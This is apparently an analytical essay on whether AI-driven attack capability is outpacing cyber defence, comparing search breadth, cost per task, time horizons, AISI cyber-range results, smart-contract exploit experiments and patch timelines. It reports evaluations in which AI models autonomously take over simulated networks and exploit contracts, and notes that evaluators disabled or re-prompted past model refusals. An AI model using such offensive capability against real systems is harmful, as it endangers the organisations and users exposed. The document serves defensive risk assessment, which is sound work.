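Samuel Groß's *Fuzzers vs. AI* (2026) compares two Google systems, an AI system and a fuzzer, that search for flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. From April to September 2026, the AI system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25 per cent. Measuring overlap this way tends to miss shared finds, and dedicated experiments put the overlap at about 60 per cent.

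The most relevant figure for the outpacing argument is how many of a searcher's finds the defender also fixes. In the seven-model comparison, the 64 most serious finds could let an attacker run code or gain control of the system. After nine months of Microsoft's updates, 54 of them no longer worked. That is much closer to the varied case than to Anderson's. However, the fixes came over nine months, and an attacker needs a flaw for only part of that time. More than half of the less serious finds still worked, perhaps because Microsoft gave them lower priority.

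Anderson's picture may be more accurate for software whose easy flaws are already gone. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports a model of the market for unknown flaws in which the flaws found by attackers and defenders overlap by 9 per cent in young software and 0.8 per cent in mature software. A defender who relies on one AI model has a similar problem if an attacker's model finds different flaws. Running several different models and a fuzzer should therefore protect better than spending the same money repeating one search.

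### The defender's advantages

Defenders can often give their models better information. Software companies have the source code and the original names of its parts, which they may withhold from everyone else. When Kim and colleagues removed those names from the Windows files, Sol found 37 per cent fewer flaws. It found 44 with 2 million tokens per component, about as many as it had averaged with 1 million when it had the names, so removing them had roughly the same effect as halving the number of tokens. This result comes from one model and has a wide margin of error. Open-source projects don't have this advantage because attackers can read the same code.

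Defenders can also search for flaws before attackers do. Google's fuzzer starts on new V8 code within hours, and its AI system reviews new code daily. If defenders catch a flaw before the code reaches users, those users are never exposed to it, however many attempts attackers make later.

Some repairs remove many flaws at once. Anderson suggests that if half of the dangerous bugs are of one type, a new compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) might remove them all. He also suggests making the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely, but doubts that software companies would accept the inconvenience. AI may reduce that inconvenience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions proposals to use AI to rewrite large amounts of code to make it more secure.

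*Formal verification* goes furthest, because it proves mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. A proof applies to every possible input, so it reduces the attacker's *p* to zero for the properties it covers, provided that the description and its assumptions are right. Developers can also find proofs by making many attempts, because a proof checker automatically rejects wrong ones. Brown and colleagues' coverage gains carried over in full to formal proofs for this reason.

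The saying that an attacker needs only one flaw also leaves out layers of defence. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), an attacker needs only one of many possible paths, but must complete every step on it. If a path needs flaws in three separate layers, and the attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each, the chance of completing the path is one in 1,000. Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* therefore describes the aim of defence as making an attack cost more than it earns.

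Layers of defence can delay an attacker whose search breadth is growing, but each tenfold increase in breadth removes much of the remaining protection. If the chance of finding each flaw rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the chance of finding all three rises a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in 1,000.

### From attempts to exposure windows

Search breadth meets one requirement of the outpacing argument better than the time horizon does, because both sides can make attempts on the same code. It also does grow exponentially. But the number of flaws that only attackers know grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of attackers' attempts to defenders'. In the program with 600 flaws, that number doesn't change if both sides' attempts grow equally fast. If the attackers' attempts grow eightfold a year and the defenders' twofold, the ratio quadruples each year, but the number of such flaws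 grows only linearly, by about 60 a year for attackers who are already well ahead.

The growth rate matters more for the time that defenders have. If both sides' attempts multiply by *g* each year and defenders make *D*/*A* times as many as attackers, they reach the same chance of finding a given flaw earlier by

$$\frac{\ln(D/A)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

If defenders can make ten times as many attempts as attackers, they are 18 months ahead when search breadth grows 4.6-fold a year, 12 months ahead when it grows tenfold, and 6 months ahead when it grows a hundredfold. If repairing a flaw and installing the fix takes nine months, defenders finish in time at the two slower rates, but at the fastest rate attackers have three months to exploit the flaw. Faster growth can hurt defenders even if they keep their tenfold advantage in attempts, unless they also speed up repairs.

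Search breadth is less useful for predicting when a particular attack will become possible, because nobody knows a hidden flaw's *p* in advance. If breadth grows tenfold a year, a tenfold error in *p* moves the predicted date by a year. Breadth is also a poor predictor of attacks on live networks, where each failed attempt may alert the defenders and end the search.

Attackers may never use a flaw that someone has found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, the security company VulnCheck could confirm attacks through only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same rate as for other flaws. These are mostly flaws that someone chose to report, so the figure is weak evidence of how often attackers use flaws they keep to themselves.

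## The cost of completing a task

Longer tasks and extra attempts both cost money, so money can measure both on one scale. It is also a ratio scale, since $200 is twice $100 and remains so when both are converted to another currency. Attackers and defenders can buy many of the same models at the same prices.

### What one success costs

The price of an attempt is a poor guide to the price of a result, because failed attempts cost money too. Suppose that an attempt costs *a*, that checking its result costs *v*, and that it succeeds with probability *p*. One success then takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so

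$$\text{cost per task} = \frac{a}{p} + \frac{v}{p}$$

The table compares two invented models.

| Model | Price of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per task, free checking | Cost per task, $5 per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $1 | 5% | $20 | $120 |
| Expensive | $10 | 60% | $17 | $25 |

The expensive model is slightly cheaper per success if checking is free. If each check costs $5, it is almost five times cheaper.

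*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure without the checking term. It calculated the measure for ten models, and assigned a problem to a human expert whenever the expert could solve it for less. On problems from the AIME mathematics exam, a correct answer cost $2.03 on average with OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, and $15.33 with a small Llama model, even though the Llama model's tokens were much cheaper. For adding two-digit numbers, the small Llama model was about 400 times cheaper than OpenAI's o1.

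The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If a model solves half of a set of problems on the first attempt every time and never solves the other half, applying the formula to its overall success rate of 50 per cent gives a misleading figure of two attempts per problem. Erol and colleagues therefore calculated the cost separately for each problem.

The cost of checking a model's output is easy to leave out because it doesn't appear on the AI company's bill. METR (2026) compares cost-based measures and writes that the ideal figure would include every cost, such as running experiments. It mentions GDPval, a test of economically valuable work, whose cost figures include both the model's bill and the time experts spend reviewing and redoing its output.

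### Cheaper performance and a more expensive frontier

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33 per cent on a set of hard science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53 per cent and cost $0.12. Epoch AI fitted a trend in which the price of matching GPT-4 on these questions fell 40-fold a year. It warned that the steepest falls were the most recent, so they might not last.

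These are prices per token, and reasoning models use many more tokens per answer than older models did. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the price of whole benchmark runs, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on the science questions (90 per cent confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 12-fold on competition mathematics. For software engineering, there were too few models to show that prices fell at all. The rate also varied widely by level of performance. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

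Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The cost of training the best models is rising too, by 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a similar split in price lists. Token prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models but showed almost no steady decline for flagship models. The economy-model decline is slower than Gundlach and colleagues found, but Du tracked a class of product rather than a fixed score, and economy models have improved as they got cheaper.

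For an attacker, what matters is how long a known capability takes to come within budget. If an attack costs *c*₀ today, the attacker can pay *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, the wait is

$$\frac{\ln(c_0/B)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

An attack that costs $100,000 would fit a $1,000 budget after 25 months if costs fall 9-fold a year, and after 8 months if they fall 900-fold a year. A hundredfold difference in the rate changes the wait by only a factor of about three.

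This calculation works only once some model can carry out the attack. Until then, the cost is effectively infinite, and price trends don't show when that will change. METR cites findings that new models improve mainly by doing tasks their predecessors could not do reliably, rather than by doing old tasks more efficiently.

### What an hour of AI work costs

The time horizon doesn't measure cost, and a model might complete longer tasks only because someone spends far more on each one. Ord examined this possibility in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* in December 2025. He defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at its 50 per cent horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. If horizons and the cost per attempt both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost per attempt grows faster than the horizon, AI becomes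 less competitive with human labour at the frontier, even as it completes longer tasks.

METR told Ord that its spending records don't directly show how much each result needed to cost. It runs each model until more spending stops helping, and often well beyond that, so the total can be many times what was needed. Ord instead used a METR chart of the task length each model can handle at each level of spending. Each model has a point where its hourly cost is lowest, which Ord calls its *sweet spot*. Past that point, longer tasks cost more per hour, until extra spending achieves almost nothing.

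Grok 4 cost about $0.40 an hour and o3 about $40 at the task lengths where each was most cost-effective, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near the limits of their abilities, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same rate as the engineer, on two-hour tasks. However, GPT-5 fails about half of the two-hour tasks. If every attempt has the same chance of success, each completed two-hour task costs $480 on average, compared with $240 for the engineer.

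Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and infers that practical use will lag further behind the horizon trend over time. The evidence seems weaker than that, because the chart covers few models, Ord did not plot costs against release dates, and METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were partly estimates. Grok 4 is a counterexample, since it came out after o3, had a longer horizon and cost far less per hour. Ord lists most of these problems himself and asks METR to do the analysis properly.

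An essay from Epoch AI responds to Ord's related argument that progress now depends on inference and therefore adds a lasting cost to every use. It argues that these costs can be large at first but are unlikely to last, because the price of a fixed capability falls quickly. Both positions can be right. If a model first does a job at ten times the human price, and that price falls fivefold a year, it matches the human price after 17 months. The lag Ord describes would keep growing only if each new capability started at a higher multiple of the human price than the last.

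Cheaper computation has a limited effect on long tasks in any case. Suppose that a model fails at a constant rate, as in Ord's half-life formula, that it starts again after each failure, and that checking is free. If AI work costs *c* an hour and human work costs *w*, a task of length *t* costs *ct* × 2^(*t*/*h*) per success with AI and *wt* with a person, where *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon. The two are equal at

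$$t = h \log_2 \frac{w}{c}$$

With *w* at $120 and *c* at $12, AI is cheaper for tasks up to 3.3 times as long as the horizon. Cutting *c* to $1.20 raises this limit to 6.6 times the horizon. Each further tenfold cut adds another 3.3 horizons, so the limit grows logarithmically as the price falls. Doubling the horizon doubles the limit.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a way to compare AI and human spending directly. Let *s*ᴬ(*x*) be the improvement that an AI agent achieves on some problem with a budget of *x* dollars, and *s*ᴴ(*x*) the improvement that people achieve with the same money. The *expenditure horizon* is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well:

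$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

The definition relies on a pattern METR sees in several earlier tests, in which agents do better than people when budgets are small and worse when budgets are large. On a chart of improvement against spending, the horizon is where the curves for agents and people cross.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8 per cent, or 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and scaled its estimates up because they were lower than the contestants' own. From these figures,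 METR settled on 16 hours for each 1 per cent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

Six AI agents then tried to beat a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. Each had 32 chips and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. METR re-ran their solutions because training times vary by chance, and an agent that keeps its best result will seem to make progress even when it has made none. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no progress, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a speed-up of about 1.5 per cent.

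The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the ideas from the two best agents good enough to adopt, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000.

The result depends heavily on the estimated cost of human progress, as METR's own check shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
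|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the assumed human cost multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by 120, and the two models' ranking reverses between the top row and the middle row. Dollars have a ratio scale, but the ratio between the two models' horizons is 0.75, 1.4 or 1.5 depending on the assumed human cost, which METR knows only roughly. A doubling time for expenditure horizons would be similarly uncertain.

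Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs. METR attributes this to its set-up, which gave agents constant access to many chips, and thinks a better one would save money without increasing the best speed-up much. The figure for humans leaves out the cost of experiments, although the two contestants had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing across all their records.

The measure also covers only agents working alone, whereas people who use AI may do better than agents or people working alone. It suits problems where progress comes in small, regular steps. It stops working once agents beat people at every budget, because the curves then never cross. METR suggests that one could then compare how much agents and people need to spend to reach the same score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* called the early results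 underwhelming but noted that newer models could change the picture. The test predates the release of Claude Fable 5.2.

### When an attack pays

A criminal who wants money has a simple break-even condition. If a successful attack brings in *V*, and each attempt also carries other costs *r*, such as the risk of arrest, the attack is worth trying when

$$V > \frac{a + v + r}{p}$$

The right-hand side is the cost per task plus *r*. As this sum falls, smaller targets become worth attacking, even if the best models gain no new capabilities. If the cost of carrying out a fraud falls from $50,000 to $50, it threatens anyone with savings as well as banks.

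The number of targets this adds depends on how their values are spread. The table's middle column has 100 targets in each power of ten, up to $10 million. In the right-hand column, small targets are more common, so their number grows 3.2-fold each time the break-even value falls tenfold.

| Break-even value | Worthwhile targets, even spread | Worthwhile targets, more small ones |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 100 | 100 |
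| $100,000 | 200 | 316 |
| $10,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| $1,000 | 400 | 3,162 |

If costs fall tenfold a year, the number of worthwhile targets grows linearly in one case and exponentially in the other. Each new group of targets also holds less money in total than the last, so the number of potential victims grows faster than the amount criminals could take.

The criminal's gain can be much smaller than the harm. Someone who disables a clinic's computers for a $5,000 ransom may do far more than $5,000 of damage. The condition also doesn't describe states or terrorists, who may attack at a loss. Their budget limits them instead, so the earlier formula for the wait applies.

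### Pricing attacks on smart contracts

Software flaws are usually hard to price. Flaws in smart contracts are an exception, because these programs hold cryptocurrency and move it according to fixed rules, so a flaw can put a measurable amount of money at risk. In a 2025 project for the Anthropic Fellows program and the research training program MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues used such contracts to measure AI models' attacks in dollars. They ran every attack in simulation.

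The main test used smart contracts that real attackers had stolen from after the models' training data ended. Three models together could have taken $4.6 million from these contracts. Over the previous year, the revenue from the best models' exploits had doubled about every 1.3 months, far faster than the time horizon or any capability index has grown.

Much of that speed comes from the amount of money in the contracts. In a year, total revenue rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, a factor of 920. The share of contracts that models could exploit rose from 2 to 56 per cent, a factor of 28. The remaining factor of 33 reflects higher revenue per exploited contract. Some of this was due to skill, since Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from one contract and GPT-5 took only $1.1 million from the same one. But Xiao and colleagues found that revenue depended mainly on how much money a contract held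 and was not meaningfully related to any measure of the attack's complexity.

Two flaws accounted for 92 per cent of the money. Without them, the total would be about $370,000, so the ability to exploit those two adds 3.6 doublings, or nearly five months of the trend. If the same money had been spread evenly over the contracts, the same models would have produced a much longer doubling time. The number of exploited contracts doubled about every two and a half months, which cannot continue because the share exploited is already 56 per cent and cannot double again. Xiao and colleagues expect the growth in revenue to level off too.

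A further experiment tested whether such attacks would be profitable. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so its profit would have been $218.

Profits can rise very quickly near break-even. Across four generations of Claude models, the tokens needed for a successful attack fell enough that the same budget bought about 3.4 times as many successes as six months earlier. If the cost of the whole search fell by that factor, it would cost about $1,020, and the profit would grow 12-fold to about $2,670. The cost could keep falling exponentially after that, but even free AI would add only another $1,020, because the profit from a given set of targets cannot exceed what they hold.

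Defenders could have run the same search for an average of $1.22 per contract. But finding these two flaws was not enough. One developer did not answer the researchers' messages, and an outside volunteer eventually rescued the money. The researchers found no way to contact the other developer, and four days after the AI discovered that flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

### Subsidies and costs that AI does not reduce

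AI companies may be selling below cost to win customers, in which case some of the fall in prices could reverse. Prices for open-weight models are less likely to stay below cost, because any firm with suitable chips can sell access to them, and a firm that did not build the model has little reason to sell at a loss for long. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score on the science questions fell 4.6-fold a year among the best-value open-weight models and 5.3-fold among all best-value models. On mathematics, the figures were 4.7 and 11.7. Subsidies or shrinking profit margins could therefore explain much of the fall in mathematics but little of it in science, though the margins of error are wide. After allowing for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, which a change in pricing policy would not undo.

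AI is only part of the cost of completing a task, which is a harder problem for the outpacing argument. In METR's speedrun, free AI would have cut most agents' costs by only 10 to 30 per cent, because the experiments would still have cost money. Likewise, criminals must still move stolen money without being caught, and defenders must still install repairs.

These other costs limit how far cheaper AI can shift the balance. Suppose that an attack and the defence against it each cost $1,000, and that AI accounts for $900 of the attack but only $200 of the defence. If AI becomes ten times cheaper, the attack costs $190 and the defence $820, so defending costs 4.3 times as much as attacking. If AI became free, the ratio would reach its maximum of 8. An exponential fall in the price of AI therefore gives the attacker a large advantage, but one that levels off. If the shares were reversed, the defender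 would gain the same advantage.

### From costs to exposure windows

The number of tasks a dollar buys at a fixed level of performance has grown exponentially. Cost per completed task accounts for the chance of success, unlike the price of tokens or the number of attempts. A fair comparison of attack and defence still needs attack success rates against defended targets and a cost of defence that includes installation.

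Cost per task is most useful for estimating when attacks that are already possible will spread. Suppose that attacking a water utility costs $50,000 and would bring in $5,000, and that the utility needs three years to replace its vulnerable equipment. If the cost falls fivefold a year, the attack becomes profitable after 17 months, which leaves the utility exposed for 19 months. At 31-fold a year, the fastest rate that Gundlach and colleagues found on the science questions, the utility is exposed for 28 months. At 1.7-fold a year, their slowest rate, the attack would not become profitable for more than four years, and the utility would have replaced its equipment by then.

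## How fast attack and defence have moved in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the best place to check the outpacing argument, because researchers have repeatedly measured AI's hacking skill and can date attacks and repairs. However, they mostly measure attack by doubling times and defence by delays, such as the number of days between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack.

### Time horizons for hacking

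AISI estimates a time horizon for hacking much as METR does for software. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports how quickly the time horizon of AI models on cyber tasks is growing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies 5.9-fold growth a year. The newer estimate starts with the reasoning models of late 2024 and uses an 80 per cent success rate. It doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

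Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI has too few long tasks to measure how much better. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so the tasks don't show at what length these models start to fail. AISI doesn't know whether these results reflect a faster trend or a single jump.

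The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, that looked at a longer period and found slower growth. The study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The horizon at 50 per cent success doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024. The best models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, could complete tasks that take an expert about three hours.

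The studies' estimates differ less for growth rates than for horizon lengths. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and found a doubling time of about five months, but a horizon of only six minutes. Growing from six minutes to three hours would take almost five doublings, or 28 months at Lyptus's recent rate, but the two results are less than a year apart. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the tasks and the test conditions.

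### What a token limit does

One of those conditions is how many tokens a model may use on a task. AISI allows 2.5 million and Lyptus allowed two million. When Lyptus gave one model five times as many, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. If the horizon is proportional to the token budget raised to a power *q*, then

$$q = \frac{\ln(10.5/3.1)}{\ln 5} \approx 0.76$$

Two measurements can't establish a power law, but they show the size of the effect. The increase in horizon is 1.76 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate. The same model has a horizon of three hours or ten hours depending on its token budget, and an attacker can pay for the larger budget. The longer horizon costs somewhat more per hour of expert work, because five times as many tokens made it only 3.4 times as long.

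AISI keeps its token limit low because, with more tokens, the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. Keeping the limit constant also lets it compare old and new models.

A fixed token limit makes models comparable, but it can also hide growth. Older models soon got stuck, so extra tokens rarely helped them. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that models released since November 2025 can make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. If a model from two years ago gains nothing from five times the tokens, while a current one gains as much as the model in the Lyptus study, a doubling time of 5.7 months under the limit becomes 4.0 months with the larger budget.

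### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model has to take over in many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first to complete a second range, Cooling Tower.

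Both networks were poorly protected. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a range with much stronger security and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73 million tokens and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The token count is 29 times what AISI allows on its shorter tasks.

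*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reported that a model solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, after AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it. The newspaper gives a time of just over five hours, presumably for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. On AISI's February trend, horizons double in about five months, so a range that takes that long to build and matches the models available at the start will be too easy by the time it is finished.

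The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network had automated protection, but nobody was monitoring it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, some of Windows's defences. A configuration error in a router also let the models reach internal services without breaking into the outer machines. AISI still regards the results as a lower bound, since better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

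Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more cautious about one of the same models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 100 per cent of tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, against 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't manage to attack fully hardened targets. "Hardened" has no standard meaning, so this need not contradict AISI. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent. The newer model was much better at breaking in but hardly better at avoiding detection, which suggests that the overall growth rate overstates how fast the danger to a well-monitored network is rising.

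AISI doesn't use its ranges to estimate time horizons, so Zero Energy adds no point to the exponential curve, but it does provide a date. In April, one model could take over a weakly defended network, and by December two models could take over a hardened network that no one was actively defending. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines the company's highest danger level for hacking in similar terms, without specifying a growth rate. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

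### How soon attackers use a published flaw

The best recent figures on real attacks come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. The number of flaws published each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use only 0.23 per cent of the flaws published in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

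Attackers have nevertheless become busier. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026. Zero-days, which attackers use before a fix exists, rose only from 8 to 11 a month. If the totals include the zero-days, exploitation of flaws that were already public nearly tripled, from about 2.5 to 7 a month. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and published descriptions of flaws. The counts are small and uneven, with 22 zero-days in August, twice the average for the year, and they include only attacks that someone noticed.

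The clearest example of speed is a flaw that defenders found using Hacktron, an AI research agent, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups did so within seven. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar pace across many flaws. The 71 per cent figure comes from Rapid7, a company that sells security products, and is a share of the flaws that attackers exploit, not of all flaws.

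Attackers can be faster still when the target is valuable. On 20 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind tens of millions of websites, announced an emergency update, which they released the next day. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws after the announcement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"*. The count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

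### How long repairs take

Repair times are harder to find, because official bodies publish deadlines more often than measurements of how fast organisations really fix flaws. In 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies two weeks, by default, to fix recent flaws that attackers were known to be using. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days".

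In the Windows experiment by Kim and colleagues, Microsoft fixed 54 of the 64 most serious flaws that AI found, or 84 per cent, within nine months. Smaller developers may well be slower, since Microsoft is one of the richest software companies in the world. The experiment measured when Microsoft changed the code, and users still had to install the update after that.

### What defenders have gained

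A doubling in published flaws can be good for defenders, because a flaw is usually published after someone has reported it so that it could be repaired. Microsoft's largest update ever, in October 2026, fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with the help of Claude. Attackers can no longer use these flaws against anyone who has installed the update.

AI also contributed to both attack and defence in the PHP emergency. Several researchers had used it over the preceding months to work out the attack. A team led by Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative, then developed the fixes. On the day of the release, an NSA (2026) advisory urged owners who couldn't update at once to take their websites offline. Many did, which ended their exposure before they could update but left them without a website for a while.

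AI can speed up the investigation of an attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes how the AI company Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct intruders' actions, which took hours instead of days. It cautions that there is no comparable human baseline for this, and no common measure of the pace of attack and defence.

Most tests of AI hacking do not measure defenders' gains. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that publicly available models had put some complex hacking tasks within reach of anyone who could install an AI coding agent. Novices using 2025 chatbots could not do these tasks. RAND notes that its exercises measured only offence, so they cannot show whether defenders gained as much.

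### The lead over open-weight models

Defenders also have a head start for as long as the best hacking models stay behind their makers' safeguards. Lyptus estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models, within AISI's range of four to seven. That happens to be Lyptus's recent doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete, so on that trend the best open-weight model can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed one can.

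Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports AISI's tentative finding that the lag is longer for complete attacks than for single steps. GLM-5.2 matched closed models in technical depth but solved none of the challenges that require a long chain of dependent steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, did better on those challenges.

Attackers who wait for an open-weight model also pay less. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 45-fold difference. DeepSeek's model refused some tasks, but this hardly hindered AISI, which asked again a few times. Anyone can permanently remove the safeguards of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have downloaded.

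### An exposure window from the available figures

Task length can measure progress in attack but not in patching. When a model's time horizon doubles, it can carry out attacks that take an expert twice as long as those it could carry out before, but installing an update on 10,000 hospital computers doesn't become a longer or shorter task in the same sense. Calendar time applies to both attack and defence, and it is enough to measure exposure windows.

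For a published flaw, the window runs from the first attack until the organisation installs the fix. The table assumes the fix is available on the day of publication.

| Time to install the fix | First attack after 7 days | First attack after 4 days | First attack at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | none | none | 1 day |
| 14 days | 7 days | 10 days | 14 days |
| 90 days | 83 days | 86 days | 90 days |

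The four-day column matches the BeyondTrust case, and 14 days is the deadline in CISA's directive. An organisation that meets that deadline is exposed for about ten days. Even exponential growth in attack speed could add at most four days to this window, because a flaw that nobody knows about until its publication cannot be attacked any earlier. Installing the fix in one day would remove the window. Better models could still do harm by letting attackers exploit far more than one flaw in 431, or break into more organisations during the same ten days.

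Flaws that attackers find for themselves need a different calculation. Suppose that defenders start to repair a set of flaws when a closed model able to find them comes out, and that attackers have to wait for an open-weight model of equal skill. Suppose also that repairs proceed at the pace of the serious Windows flaws, with the same fraction of the remainder fixed every month. The share still open after *t* months is

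$$\left(\frac{10}{64}\right)^{t/9}$$

| Attackers' lag | Serious flaws still open when attackers get the model |
|---|---|
| 10 months | 13% |
| 7 months | 24% |
| 6 months | 29% |
| 4 months | 44% |
| None | 100% |

With the lag of six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025, 13 to 29 per cent of the flaws would still be open. With the newer lag of four to seven months, 24 to 44 per cent would be. If the defence counts as ready once 84 per cent of the flaws are fixed, attackers have a window of two to five months. Adding two weeks for installation extends the window to roughly two and a half to five and a half months.

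This estimate is rough. The Windows figure comes from one company and a single test, and it covers a period when Microsoft may have been slower to find flaws than it is now. The lag could also be longer for models as good as Mythos Preview, since AISI measured it on their weaker predecessors. An attacker who steals a closed model or gets round its safeguards faces no lag, so the last row applies. The window could be anywhere from zero to a year or more, depending on how quickly a company repairs its software.

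For Zero Energy, the same lag of four to seven months, counted from AISI's announcement on 1 December 2026, would bring an open-weight model of similar skill between April and July 2027. Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, but warns that the test does not prove that AI can break into any hardened organisation. A two-year security programme started now would finish well over a year after that model arrives, whether the hacking horizon doubles every 4.7 months or every eight.

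### A race against a migration timetable

A single discovery can create a period of vulnerability without any trend behind it. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December 2026 are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. Nobody could have predicted the date of discovery from a curve of hacking skill, and outsiders cannot plot the discovery on such a curve now because the companies are withholding their methods and exact timelines.

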